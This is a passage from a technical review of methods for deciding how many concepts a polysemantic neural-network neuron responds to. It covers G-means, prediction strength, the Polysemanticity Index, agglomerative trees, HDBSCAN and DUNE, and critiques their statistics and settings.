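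Hamerly and Elkan's method, G-means (2003), doesn't require round clusters. It splits a cluster in two with k-means, draws a line through the two new centroids, and records where each point falls along that line. It then computes the Anderson–Darling statistic, which measures how far these positions depart from a bell curve. G-means keeps the split if the statistic exceeds 1.87 and undoes it otherwise. In an example with two real clusters, the first split scored 38.1, and further splits of the two halves scored 0.39 and 0.50, so G-means stopped at two clusters.

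G-means found the right number for the five stretched clusters. On 6,000 images of handwritten digits, it found 31 clusters and X-means found 715, of which 369 contained a single image. Thirty-one is still about three times the number of digits, though some of the extra clusters may represent different ways of writing the same digit.

A reference set would cause G-means a problem that doesn't appear in these experiments. Suppose that 100 images form one round cloud in 2,048 dimensions, and someone divides them into two halves at random. Each image helps determine the centroid of its own half, so the line between the centroids leans a little toward every image in one half and away from every image in the other. In p dimensions, these small effects add up to a separation of about

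$$2\sqrt{p/n}$$

standard deviations. That is about nine here, so the images form two widely separated groups along the line even though the division was random. The Anderson–Darling statistic would be well above ten, and G-means would keep the split. Hamerly and Elkan had reduced the digit images to 50 dimensions by projecting them onto random directions, and with 6,000 images the same effect amounts to less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

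A random projection helps less when there are only 100 images. Reducing 500 numbers to ten would shrink the false separation to 0.6 standard deviations, but it would also shrink the distance between two concepts in the earlier example from 14 standard deviations to about two, making them barely distinguishable.

### Looking for two peaks

A bell curve is a strict standard for a single concept, because the distribution of the concept's images could easily be lopsided or uneven without forming two groups. The *dip test* only checks whether the distribution of a set of numbers has more than one peak. It finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve, which gives the share of values below each point, is closest to that of the numbers. The largest remaining gap between the two curves is called the dip, and a large dip is evidence for at least two peaks.

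The dip test works on one number per image, so the researcher first has to reduce each vector to a single number. Testing each axis separately wouldn't help with the 500-number example. Two concepts in that example are 14 standard deviations apart along the line joining their centers, but only about 0.6 standard deviations apart on each of the 500 axes, so every axis would show one peak. Projecting the vectors onto the line between the k-means centroids would show two peaks, but so would doing the same for the random halves of a structureless cloud.

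The test can also be run on the distances between all pairs of images, which doesn't require choosing a direction. In the 500-number example, the squared distances are around 500 for images of the same concept and 600 for images of different concepts, and typically vary by 30 to 40 around those values. A histogram would show two overlapping peaks. But the 4,950 distances between 100 images are far from independent, so the test's usual error rates don't apply. A single concept photographed against two distinct backgrounds could also produce two peaks.

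### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

The trouble with the line between centroids is one case of a more general mistake, testing whether groups differ on the same values used to form them. Suppose a neuron has one concept, and its images vary along a single bell curve. K-means cuts the curve near the middle, into halves whose means are 1.6 standard deviations apart. With 100 images, an ordinary t-test for a difference between the halves gives a value of about 13, when anything above 2 usually counts as significant. The t-test is valid only if the groups are formed without using the values, but k-means forms them to make the values differ.

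Comparing the clusters with shuffled labels has the same weakness. Bai and Chu link nearby points in a graph and count the links that stay inside a cluster. In a simulated example with three clusters of 20 points each, 56 of the 59 links stayed inside a cluster. Their formula gives an average of 19 when the cluster labels are shuffled at random, which they describe as the case of no clusters. But k-means would put most neighboring points together even in a structureless cloud, so it would also keep far more than 19 links inside clusters. The comparison would therefore be a poor test of whether K is 1, though Bai and Chu use it only to choose among values of K from two upward, where this matters less.

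*Selective inference* corrects the t-test by taking the clustering into account. The corrected test calculates how often a single group of images would produce a difference this large among data sets that k-means would have divided in the same way, rather than between two fixed halves. Cutting the bell curve this way normally produces a difference of 1.6 standard deviations, so the corrected test does not count that difference as significant.

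The correction depends on knowing how the images of one concept vary. With 2,048 axes, a full description of that variation has about 2.1 million entries, too many to estimate from 100 images. A researcher would have to assume something simpler, such as equal variation in every direction. If the images of a single concept form a long cloud, its two halves will differ by more than the assumption allows, and the test will again return two clusters.

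A researcher can cluster half of the images, find the line between the two centroids, and use the dip test to look for two peaks in the positions of the other half along that line. The second half did not influence the line's direction, so a structureless cloud shows one peak, and so does a long cloud without a gap. This works better than a t-test on the second half, because assigning those images to the nearest centroid sorts them by the same values that the t-test then compares. Two concepts from the 500-number example would still be about 13 standard deviations apart with 50 images in each half. However, a rare concept with five images would leave only two or three for the test, which is too few to form a visible peak.

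### Splits that come out the same way twice

Tibshirani and Walther's method, *prediction strength*, also divides the images into two halves, but it looks at whether both halves lead to the same clusters. It runs k-means on each half separately. It then assigns the images in the second half to the centroids from the first and checks which pairs stay together. If cluster j in the second half contains $n_j$ images, the score is

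$$\mathrm{ps}(K) = \min_{j}\ \frac{\text{ordered pairs in cluster } j \text{ that the first half's centroids keep together}}{n_j(n_j-1)} .$$

Because the score is a minimum over clusters, one unreliable cluster is enough to make it low. With K = 1, every pair stays together, so the score is always 1. Tibshirani and Walther average the score over several random divisions of the data and choose the largest K whose average is at least 0.8 or 0.9. A neuron therefore gets K = 1 when no split is reproducible enough to reach that threshold.

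This method did very well on small samples with many dimensions. It found all three clusters in all 50 trials with 99 points in 1,000 dimensions, and it reported a single cluster in all 50 trials where the data had only one. A round cloud has no preferred direction for a split, so in many dimensions two independent splits are almost at right angles. About half of the pairs in a cluster then stay together, which is well below the threshold.

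A harder example used gene measurements from 85 breast cancer patients, whose tumors an earlier study had sorted into at least four types. The scores for one to four clusters were 1.00, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.34, so the method recommended a single cluster. But when Tibshirani and Walther compared the types in pairs, one pair scored 0.92. That score may be too high, because the types came from the same data, but it shows that the method can choose K = 1 for a whole dataset even when two groups in it look distinct.

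In 2006, Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál raised a theoretical objection to choosing K by stability. They showed that with enough data, whether a method like k-means gives stable clusters depends on whether its objective has a single best solution, not on whether K is right. For example, splitting a round cloud in two gives unstable clusters because many splits are equally good. But k-means will consistently split a long cloud across the middle, because that is the one best split, even though the cloud is a single group.

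Some of Tibshirani and Walther's results illustrate the objection. For the two long clusters, prediction strength with k-means gave the right answer in 27 of 50 trials but chose four clusters in 19, probably by cutting each one in half. More images would make such cuts more reproducible, which is a concern for reference sets as large as Bağcı and colleagues' 400,000 tokens. With about 100 images, prediction strength still seems a better first check for K = 1 than the gap statistic. A low score is fairly good evidence against a particular split, though splitting a single concept that varies mostly in one direction could also produce a high score.

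### The Polysemanticity Index

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, by Manan Gupta and Dhruv Kumar, describes a test designed specifically for neurons. The test, called the Polysemanticity Index, combines three scores and compares each with a null distribution, the values that the score takes when there is no structure to find.

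They applied it to the last two main blocks of ResNet-50, called layer3 and layer4, the second of which has 2,048 neurons. For each neuron, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most and described each patch with 512 numbers from CLIP. They ran k-means for K from two to five and kept the K with the highest average silhouette. The three scores are:

- S, the average silhouette for that K.
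- Q, which measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.
- D, which measures how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. CLIP compares the average of the cluster with 1,602 text prompts, and D is the difference in similarity between the best and second-best prompts, averaged over clusters.

For each score X, Gupta and Kumar generated 20 null values with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and converted the score to

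$$\hat X = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{X-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score at the level of chance becomes 0.5, and one far above chance approaches 1. The index is the product $\hat S\,\hat Q\,\hat D$, so it is about 0.125 at chance and high only if all three parts are high.

To check the index, Gupta and Kumar compared real neurons with randomized data. They report the AUROC, the same measure as PRISM's AUC, for how often a real neuron scores higher than a null case:

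| Score | AUROC, layer4 | AUROC, layer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete index | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| Ŝ only | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Q̂ only | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| D̂ only | 0.874 | 0.820 |

Their text also gives 0.599 for the complete index in layer4, but the introduction says about 0.99, so that is presumably a misprint.

The perfect result for Ŝ is the strangest number in the table. To create null data for S, Gupta and Kumar rotate all 50 vectors with the same random rotation. A rotation R doesn't change any distance:

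$$\lVert Rx_i - Rx_j\rVert = \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert .$$

Rotation preserves distances, so two clear groups keep the same silhouette afterward. Gupta and Kumar note this, but wrongly conclude that any clusters in the rotated data must be due to chance. If k-means starts from corresponding points, it finds the same clusters, so every null value equals S and Ŝ is exactly 0.5 for every neuron. The AUROC should then also be 0.5. Random starting points for k-means could add some noise, but noise alone wouldn't perfectly separate real neurons from null cases.

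The code may therefore do something other than what the paper describes. Gupta and Kumar attribute the high AUROC to random rotations destroying the geometric structure, which would be true if each vector had its own rotation. The patches would then become 50 unrelated directions, with silhouettes close to zero. Almost any real set of patches would have a higher silhouette, including 50 dog faces that fall loosely into two poses, so an AUROC of 1.000 would be easy to achieve and would not be evidence of how many concepts a neuron has. Or they may have run k-means more thoroughly on the real data than on the rotated data. The null values would then be nearly identical and slightly too low, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation would turn a trivial difference into a large z.

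Q and D have more sensible null distributions, but neither tests for a second concept. For Q, Gupta and Kumar shuffle the cluster labels, which tests whether the clusters are related to the image classes. If a neuron responds only to dogs, k-means may well group the patches by breed, and Q̂ would be high because many breeds are separate classes. D is higher for clusters that are easy to name, but it doesn't involve comparing one cluster's name with another's, so two clusters of dog faces could both score well. The 1,602 prompts are 267 concepts in six wordings each. Unless the code combines the wordings, the best and second-best prompts could both be wordings of "dog", and D would measure a difference in phrasing.

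Even with a better null, a high AUROC would not show that polysemantic neurons can be told apart from monosemantic ones, because it compares real neurons with random data. If the table were read as a test for polysemanticity, nearly every neuron in layer4 would count as polysemantic. Yet Dreyer and colleagues took most neurons in that layer to be rather monosemantic, and Gupta and Kumar themselves present one layer4 neuron, with a lower index, as a consistent detector of dog faces.

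More modestly, Gupta and Kumar suggest ranking neurons by the index to pick candidates for closer study. But the ranking is not very stable. With 40 patches per neuron instead of 50, it correlated only 0.42 with the original. Gupta and Kumar also found higher values in layer4 than in layer3 and concluded that polysemanticity increases with depth. However, Q and D could rise with depth even if the number of concepts per neuron stayed the same, because neurons in layer4 respond to larger patches that more often show whole objects, which probably makes their clusters easier to match with classes and names.

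### A null distribution with one concept in it

A valid null for the silhouette has to represent a neuron with one concept, including the ordinary variation among its images. How much of that variation the null data keep determines what a high score means:

| Null data | What a high silhouette would show |
|---|---|
| All vectors rotated together | Nothing, since the silhouette can't change |
| Each vector rotated separately | The patches are not unrelated directions |
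| Values on each axis shuffled between patches | The axes are correlated, as they can be for one concept |
| Random points from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same mean and covariance | The groups are more distinct than the shape of the cloud explains |
| Patches that show one known concept | The groups are more distinct than those within a typical concept |

The bell-shaped cloud is probably the most practical baseline. It has the same covariance as the real vectors, meaning that it varies as much in each direction, so it keeps any elongated shape but not a gap in the middle. For two equally common concepts in the 500-number example, the silhouette is 0.087, while a single bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance scores about 0.06 when k-means cuts it in two. A neuron with one concept and the same elongated shape would also score about 0.06. That score is unremarkable against this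 baseline but would look highly significant against unrelated directions.

The researcher would need to simplify the covariance, because 50 patches are too few to determine all its entries for 512 numbers. They would also need to repeat the whole procedure on each artificial set, including the search over K from two to five, because picking the best of four silhouette scores raises the result even when there are no groups. The gap statistic similarly accounts for the effect of clustering by clustering the artificial data.

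Twenty artificial sets per neuron are too few. Even if the real silhouette is higher than all 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 5 percent. Testing 2,048 monosemantic neurons at that level would label about 100 of them polysemantic by chance. A few thousand sets per neuron would allow a much stricter threshold but would take more computing time.

With a valid null, a researcher could conclude that a neuron's patches form more than one group in CLIP's embedding space. But the groups might differ only in background, as with the dogs by the sea and the dogs on grass. Applying the same test to contribution vectors would come closer to testing whether the network computes more than one thing.

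## Can the clustering algorithm find the number itself?

Unlike k-means, some algorithms return the number of clusters. Agglomerative clustering merges the images into a tree, and density-based clustering finds regions where many images lie close together. Neither requires K as an input, but both have other settings that affect how many clusters they produce.

### Merging images into a tree

Agglomerative clustering starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. A rule called the linkage defines "closest". O'Mahony and colleagues used Ward linkage, which always chooses the merger that raises the k-means objective J the least. If the two clusters have a and b images and their centroids are a distance d apart, common software records the merger at the height

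$$h = \sqrt{\frac{2ab}{a+b}}\;d ,$$

so two single images merge at a height equal to the distance between them.

For the six points at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, the three pairs of neighbouring points form at height 1. Two of the pairs then merge at 14.1, and the last pair joins them at 24.5. To get clusters from this tree, the researcher picks a *cut height* and ignores all mergers above it. A cut between 1 and 14.1 gives three clusters, a cut between 14.1 and 24.5 gives two, and a higher cut gives one. This method can therefore give K = 1, which a search for the best silhouette cannot.

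O'Mahony and colleagues set the cut height to 15 for their layer of Inception V3. Their trees for two neurons show how much depends on that number:

| Cut height | Clusters for neuron 35 | Clusters for neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 16.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Above 28 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 35 responds to apples and sports scenes, and its third cluster contains the few pictures of nets. The division into apples and sports appears at every cut from about 16 to 28, so it barely depends on the exact cut, but the net cluster disappears if the cut rises by about one unit.

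Neuron 1 responds to underwater pictures. Cutting the tree at a height between about 14 and 17 separates scuba divers from general scenes such as coral, and cutting it higher puts them together. It is unclear from the tree whether "underwater" is one concept or two, and Nguyen's neuron for turtles and divers raised almost the same question. The tree does show that this division is much less pronounced than the one between apples and sports. O'Mahony and colleagues present the choice of height as a benefit, since a user can decide how finely to divide concepts. They suggest that concepts may vary continuously in activation space, in which case there would be no single correct height.

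### Why one cut height treats neurons differently

With Ward linkage, a fixed cut height applies different standards of similarity to different neurons, because the height of a merger depends on the number of images in each cluster as well as the distance between their centroids. With n = 100 images and a cut at 15, two equally common concepts stay separate if their centroids are more than 2.1 apart. If one concept has 95 images and the other has five, the centroids must be more than 4.9 apart.

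This may have affected the nets. If their cluster held three images and the rest were split about equally between apples and sports, the heights of 16 and 28 imply that the nets' centroid was about 6.7 from the nearest other centroid, while the centroids of the final two clusters were 4.0 apart. The nets would then be the most distinctive of the three groups, but the first to be merged into another cluster. Part of the 6.7 would be noise, because the mean of three images is unreliable.

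O'Mahony and colleagues say that the cut height needs tuning for each layer, but it also has to change with the size of the reference set, n. Two equally common concepts merge at a height of √(n/2) · d, so collecting four times as many images doubles that height. A cut that gives one cluster for 100 images could therefore give two for 400 images of the same kind.

### Keeping the whole tree

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* uses cluster trees for neurons in the language model GPT2-small. It collects up to 100 text excerpts per neuron. To catch a wider range of behavior, it takes the first excerpts it finds that reach 75 percent of the neuron's maximum activation, rather than the 100 strongest. The distance between two excerpts is one minus the cosine similarity of their contribution vectors, and the method cuts the tree at a distance of 0.5. It also keeps the full tree, so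 a reader can see which clusters would merge next.

One neuron in the seventh of the model's 12 layers has six clusters at this cut. Two of them concern numbers of events and are close together in the tree. Because readers have the tree and not just "K = 6", someone who counts these two as one concept can say that the neuron has five, and others can see which clusters were merged.

Each height in this tree is the average distance between the members of two clusters. This average does not shrink when one cluster is small, which helps with rare concepts. In another neuron, one behavior outnumbers a second by almost 50 to 1, and the tree still separates them. With Ward linkage, if the distance between centroids were the same, groups of 2 and 98 excerpts would merge at less than a third of the height at which two groups of 50 would. But average distances also let a single odd excerpt remain as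 its own cluster, so a count of clusters at a fixed cut may include outliers as well as concepts.

The study also provides a comparison that was missing from the work on image models. Its author clustered the unweighted inputs to each neuron and compared the result with clusters of contribution vectors. With contribution vectors, the typical distance within a cluster fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Distances in two spaces aren't strictly comparable, but the ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster distance rose from about 2 to 3.5. This suggests that the weights help, not just the choice of layer.

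### Clusters as dense regions

HDBSCAN, which Ricardo Campello, Davoud Moulavi and Jörg Sander introduced in 2013, also builds a tree, but it asks for a smallest acceptable cluster instead of a cut height. It works as follows:

1. For each item, it finds the distance to the m-th nearest neighbor. This distance is short in crowded regions and long in sparse ones.
2. It redefines the distance between two items as the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and the two neighbor distances from the first step. Items in sparse regions end up far from everything, so a few stray items between two groups cannot link them.
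3. It merges the items into a tree, always joining the two groups with the smallest gap between any of their members.
4. It then goes through the tree from the top, lowering the distance at which items count as connected. If a group breaks into two parts that both reach the *minimum cluster size*, HDBSCAN records two new clusters. If one part is too small, its items drop out and the rest continues as the same cluster.

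Items that end up in none of the selected clusters remain unassigned, an option that PURE's rule lacks.

HDBSCAN divides a cloud of points only where the density dips, while k-means readily cuts a long cloud in half. If the pictures of dogs range smoothly from close-ups to distant animals, HDBSCAN can keep them in one cluster. But a small sample can have dips by chance, and two common backgrounds can produce a real dip unrelated to the number of concepts.

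The minimum cluster size also limits how rare a concept can be and still be found. For the neuron with 90 images of dogs, five of text and five of wheels, HDBSCAN can find all three concepts if the minimum is five. If the minimum is ten, it misses the text and the wheels, and the neuron appears to have one concept and ten unexplained images.

### Leaf and excess of mass

The fourth step usually produces clusters inside other clusters, such as dogs and wolves inside a larger cluster of both. HDBSCAN offers two ways to choose among them. *Leaf* selection takes the clusters that never split again. *Excess of mass* tends to select clusters that persist over a wide range of densities, where density is one divided by the connection distance. To score a cluster, it takes the range of densities over which each item belonged to the cluster and adds up these ranges. It keeps a larger cluster if the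 cluster's score exceeds the combined score of the clusters inside it.

Suppose the earlier neuron for dogs, wolves and cars responds to 20 images of each. Images of the same concept are 0.4 apart, dogs and wolves are 0.7 apart, and both are 1 from the cars. The combined cluster of dogs and wolves appears at a density of 1/1 = 1 and splits at 1/0.7 = 1.43, so it scores 40 × 0.43 = 17. The separate dog and wolf clusters last from 1.43 to 1/0.4 = 2.5 and together score 40 × 1.07 = 43. Excess of mass therefore keeps them separate, whereas the silhouette merged them at the same distances.

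If dogs and wolves were only 0.5 apart, the larger cluster would score 40 and the separate ones 20, so excess of mass would merge them. It would do so at any distance below about 0.57. Leaf selection would return three clusters in both cases, because it ignores how slight a division is as long as both sides are large enough. It therefore tends to count facets as separate concepts.

### How DUNE turns clusters into subunits

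In DUNE, Bağcı and colleagues cluster the scaled contribution vectors with HDBSCAN, using leaf selection and a minimum cluster size of 1,000 by default.

HDBSCAN also gives each item a membership probability, which is high for items in the dense core of a cluster and lower toward its edge. DUNE averages the vectors in each cluster using these probabilities as weights, so the core counts most, and unassigned items have no influence. Let $r_{kj}$ be the entry for lower neuron j in the scaled average for cluster k. To decide which subunits receive the weight $w_j$ from that lower neuron, DUNE looks for the smallest set S of clusters with

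$$\rho \cdot \min_{k\in S} |r_{kj}| \;>\; \max_{k\notin S} |r_{kj}| ,$$

where ρ is the margin, between 0 and 1. The members of S share $w_j$ equally, or all K subunits do if no such set exists. Each subunit's share of the neuron's constant equals its average share of the weights, which keeps the sum of the subunits exact.

DUNE tries 20 values of ρ for each neuron and keeps the one for which each subunit responds most strongly to its own cluster and least to the others. A larger ρ makes it easier for a single cluster to get all of a weight. At ρ = 1, the cluster with the largest entry always gets it, however small its lead. With the automatic choice of ρ, the subunits' top images had a coherence of 62.7 on a scale of 100. Fixed values from 0.05 to 0.95 all gave 62 to 65, while using ρ = 1 for every neuron gave about 50. The automatic choice therefore saves a researcher from picking a value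 but doesn't visibly improve on a fixed value between 0.05 and 0.95.

DUNE gives every weight to one or more subunits, so the subunits can still respond to a concept that is too rare to form a cluster, even though its items are left out of the averages. If a neuron responds to dogs, text and a few wheels, and the wheels remain unassigned, DUNE makes two subunits. The detector of round rims might have entries of 0.02 in the dog average and 0.01 in the text average. With ρ = 0.6, the dog subunit gets the whole weight, since 0.6 × 0.02 is more than 0.01, and it then responds to wheels. With ρ = 0.5, both subunits respond to wheels at half strength.

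### HDBSCAN against k-means

Bağcı and colleagues compared two clustering algorithms on the 768 neurons in the last layer of a DINOv2 transformer. They replaced HDBSCAN with k-means and kept the rest of DUNE the same. They used K = 8 for every neuron, which matches HDBSCAN's average, so both versions had the same total number of subunits. The table uses the three measures from the earlier comparison with activation clusters: how coherent a unit's top images are, how well one concept predicts its activation, and how vision-language models ranked the five versions.

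| Method | Coherence | Prediction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | – |
| Random groups of weights | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |
| K-means, K = 8 | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| HDBSCAN | 64.9 | 34.1 | 1 |

Both clustering algorithms do far better than the random split. HDBSCAN is clearly better on coherence, while k-means is slightly better on prediction, by a margin not much larger than the variation between runs.

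This is decent evidence for using HDBSCAN, but weaker evidence that it finds the right K. The two versions differ in how many clusters each neuron gets and in how they form them. HDBSCAN builds its averages mainly from dense cores, which should make the top images more alike even if K is wrong. A third version could separate the two effects by running k-means with the number of clusters HDBSCAN found for each neuron, much as O'Mahony and colleagues pass K from a tree to k-means. If it matched HDBSCAN, the varying K would explain the advantage.

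### Changing HDBSCAN's settings

Bağcı and colleagues then changed one setting at a time, using a smaller reference set of 60,000 tokens. The neighbor count is the m in HDBSCAN's first step. UMAP, which DUNE normally doesn't use, compresses vectors to a few dimensions.

| Change from the default | Coherence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 28.6 |
| Neighbor count 500 | 61.9 | 28.9 |
| Minimum cluster size 500 | 61.1 | 30.0 |
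| Excess of mass instead of leaf | 60.1 | 29.7 |
| Neighbor count 100 | 58.4 | 31.6 |
| Minimum cluster size 250 | 58.1 | 34.5 |
| Minimum cluster size 100 | 58.0 | 35.6 |
| Neighbor count 1 | 55.1 | 35.3 |
| UMAP before clustering | 54.2 | 39.2 |

They conclude that DUNE is robust to these choices. That is fair in that every version beats random splitting, which scored 34.5 and 12.0. But the two measures rank the settings in nearly opposite order. The default has the highest coherence and the lowest prediction score, and UMAP has the reverse. Someone who cared most about prediction would choose quite different settings, and neither measure is obviously better for counting concepts.

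The sweep also can't show whether K is robust, because Bağcı and colleagues don't give the number of subunits for each setting. A smaller minimum cluster size produces more clusters, as they note elsewhere, so the number probably changed a lot. The standard software uses the minimum cluster size as the neighbor count by default, so the three rows with a smaller minimum probably change both settings at once.

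### Two other automatic counts

Lee and colleagues also set K separately for each neuron. Their method, SPICE, works on both convolutional networks and transformers because it avoids backward-tracing rules that must be adapted to each type of network. The ICML 2026 abstract says that SPICE determines the number of clusters automatically, but it does not state the rule or which setting or threshold replaces K.

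*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies HDBSCAN to written explanations of language-model neurons. GPT-4o writes explanations from text that strongly activates a neuron, then splits them into single conditions, each starting with "This neuron activates when". An embedding model turns these sentences into vectors, and HDBSCAN clusters the vectors with a minimum cluster size of two. A later step rewrites one explanation per cluster to better predict the neuron's activation, but doesn't change the number of clusters.

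K counts groups of sentences, so it depends on what GPT-4o wrote and how often it repeated itself. A condition whose sentence resembles no other cannot form a cluster. One concept described at several levels of detail can also form several clusters, which seems to have happened with neuron 12085 in the fifth layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Its three final explanations are the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a notable institution or event, and the names of towns in general. Each includes the one before it. They may be competing descriptions of a single concept, in which case counting them as three would make the neuron look more polysemantic than it is.

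Liu and colleagues found averages of about 4.5 to 5.5 clusters per neuron in four layers of Llama, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Llama's neurons may really respond to more concepts, or GPT-4o may have written more varied explanations for them. The study doesn't separate these two possibilities.

### Does HDBSCAN discover K?

Bağcı and colleagues say that HDBSCAN "discovers" the number of subunits "automatically per unit". This is accurate for a single neuron with fixed settings, but they chose the settings to reach a target for the whole layer. They wanted to compare DUNE with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a layer as a larger set of features, and a fair comparison needs about the same number of units. So they chose a target *expansion factor*, the mean number of subunits per neuron, and adjusted n or the minimum cluster size until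 DUNE came close to it.

The same DINOv2 layer received three different averages in this way:

| n | Minimum cluster size | Minimum as a share of n | Mean subunits per neuron | Coherence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 1.7% | 3.96 | 62.7 | 28.6 |
| 400,000 | 1,000 | 0.25% | 8 | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| 400,000 | 750 | 0.19% | 11.41 | 66.8 | 36.2 |

All three rows used the same network and neurons. Lowering the minimum from 1,000 to 750 tokens raised the average by more than 40 percent. The target for the last row was 16, but DUNE reached only 11.41, so the settings do not control the average precisely.

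Raising n lowers the share of the reference set that a cluster needs and adds weaker activations. Bağcı and colleagues kept two random tokens from each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images. The top 60,000 are the strongest 2 percent of these tokens, and the top 400,000 are the strongest 16 percent. Some of the additional clusters may therefore be concepts to which the neuron responds only moderately, and others may be groups that were too small to count before. Raising n and the minimum cluster size by the same factor would help separate the two effects.

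The scores in the table don't show a best setting either. Coherence and prediction both improve as the average number of clusters rises from about 4 to 11, and neither peaks. Choosing by these scores alone would mean continuing to add clusters, as it would with the k-means objective.

A minimum of 1,000 tokens is also small enough to separate facets of one concept. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class, or about 2,600 of the sampled tokens, and many of its classes are dog breeds. A neuron that responds to all dogs could get a separate subunit for each of several breeds if their contribution vectors differ enough. Leaf selection would make this more likely. However, HDBSCAN doesn't split every neuron. One of the illustrated neurons stayed whole at n = 400,000, as did 95 of the 768 neurons in a run with 60,000 tokens.

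The same question applies to the language-model results. In a small Gemma model, Bağcı and colleagues used excess of mass, a minimum of 250 and n = 100,000, and aimed for an average of about 25. They divided neuron 139 into 24 subunits, eight of which have published descriptions. Three of the eight concern scripts and file paths, HTML and CSS code, and font styles in web design or programming. Other subunits respond to biology and to the Middle East, so the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but it may respond to considerably fewer than 24 unrelated concepts.

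K can vary even with the same data and settings. HDBSCAN has no random starting point, but the accelerated version that Bağcı and colleagues used produces small numerical differences. As a result, repeated runs sometimes split a neuron into a different number of subunits. The runs were still 92 percent similar on average, after a penalty for subunits with no match in the other run, so this is a minor problem compared with the choice of settings.

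Once the settings fix the average, the data determine how the subunits are distributed. One neuron stays whole and another gets eight because of their contribution vectors. Even if the individual numbers mean little, they might show which neurons are more polysemantic than others. Bağcı and colleagues don't report whether this ranking stays the same when the settings change. They could check by comparing each neuron's K in the runs that averaged four, eight and eleven. If the same neurons had the most subunits each time, the ranking would reflect something about the network, although the average would still reflect the experimenters' target.

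## Why do studies find different numbers of concepts?

Published counts range from one cluster per neuron to an average of more than 25 across a layer. Differences between networks may explain part of that range, but the studies also used different vectors, layers, reference sets and limits on K. The table lists the main counts and the settings used to obtain them.

| Study | Network and layer | n | Vectors | Permitted K | Result |
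|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyer and colleagues | ResNet-50, second-to-last layer | 100 images | CLIP embeddings | 2 | Marked gain from splitting in a few hundred of 2,048 neurons |
| O'Mahony and colleagues | Inception V3, near the end | 100 images | Activation vectors | Any, with at least 5 images per cluster | 1 or 2 in three examples |
| Gupta and Kumar | ResNet-50, layer4 | 50 patches | CLIP embeddings | 2 to 5 | Mostly 2 or 3 among high-scoring neurons |
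| Kopf and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, three layers | 1,000 excerpts | Text embeddings | 5 | 5 for every neuron |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, four layers | Sentences from GPT-4o's explanations | Text embeddings | Any, with at least 2 sentences per cluster | Averages of about 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Bağcı and colleagues | DINOv2-B/14, layer 12 | 60,000 tokens | Contribution vectors | Any, with at least 1,000 tokens per cluster | 673 of 768 neurons split, average 3.96 |
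| Bağcı and colleagues | DINOv2-B/14, layer 12 | 400,000 tokens | Contribution vectors | Any, with at least 1,000 tokens per cluster | Average 8, examples from 1 to 8 |
| Bağcı and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, layer 16 | 100,000 tokens | Contribution vectors | Any, with at least 250 tokens per cluster | Average 25.66; 24, 19 and 24 for three neurons |

Lee and colleagues also used SPICE to compare polysemanticity across layers and between convolutional networks and transformers. They call it the first systematic comparison of the two kinds of network, but their abstract gives no counts.

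Some of these results are a poor guide to the typical neuron. Kopf and colleagues chose five clusters in advance, so they didn't measure how many concepts each neuron has. Dreyer and colleagues also fixed K, and their "few hundred" counts only the neurons that gain a lot from a two-way split, which is probably fewer than the number of polysemantic neurons. When they looked at five random neurons from the same layer, three seemed polysemantic. If only 300 of the 2,048 were, a random sample of five would contain three or more about 2.5 percent of the time. The sample may have been a fluke, but it seems more likely that many polysemantic neurons, including those with three concepts, gain too little from a two-way split to be counted.

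The DUNE examples are misleading in the same direction. Bağcı and colleagues illustrate eight DINOv2 neurons, one for each K from one to eight. The layer's average is eight, so some neurons must have more, and the examples show only the lower part of the range. The three language-model examples are also below their layer's average. In the run with 60,000 tokens, the 673 neurons that DUNE split have about 4.4 subunits on average.

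### The permitted range

The limit of five clusters doesn't seem to be why Gupta and Kumar found so few per neuron. When a neuron responds to unrelated concepts, the silhouette score rises with K until each concept has its own cluster. If many neurons responded to five or more concepts, many would therefore have been split into five clusters, but very few had four or five.

They take this as support for their assumption that polysemantic neurons usually respond to only a few distinct concepts. That is a reasonable reading, but choosing K by silhouette score also tends to merge related concepts. A neuron that responds to eight concepts in three loose groups could get K = 3 without reaching the cap.

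The lower limit probably affects the results more, because a neuron that responds to one concept has to be counted as having at least two. Gupta and Kumar show the distribution only for neurons with a high index, which should remove some of these neurons, but not necessarily one that responds to several breeds of dog.

### Vectors and layers

Both ResNet-50 counts come from CLIP embeddings, while DUNE's come from contribution vectors. Switching between them could raise or lower K. Using CLIP embeddings would add a concept for neuron 271, which may detect triangles, while using contribution vectors could add one for a neuron that detects dog heads facing either way. None of these studies reports K for the same neurons with both kinds of vector, so the size of the effect is unknown.

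Besides depth, the layers differ in their use of a ReLU and in their width. In ResNet-50, the neurons' outputs pass through a ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately and so somewhat favors lining up concepts with individual neurons. The transformer neurons that Bağcı and colleagues split are outputs of a block's last linear step, which the network adds to a running total without a ReLU. Concepts may well be spread more freely over these neurons, so that each neuron responds to more of them. The transformer layers are also narrower, with 768 neurons in DINOv2-B/14 and 640 in the Gemma model, against 2,048 in ResNet-50, so by the pigeonhole argument each neuron may have to respond to more concepts. Both explanations fit the table, but no experiment here separates them from the effects of the clustering method.

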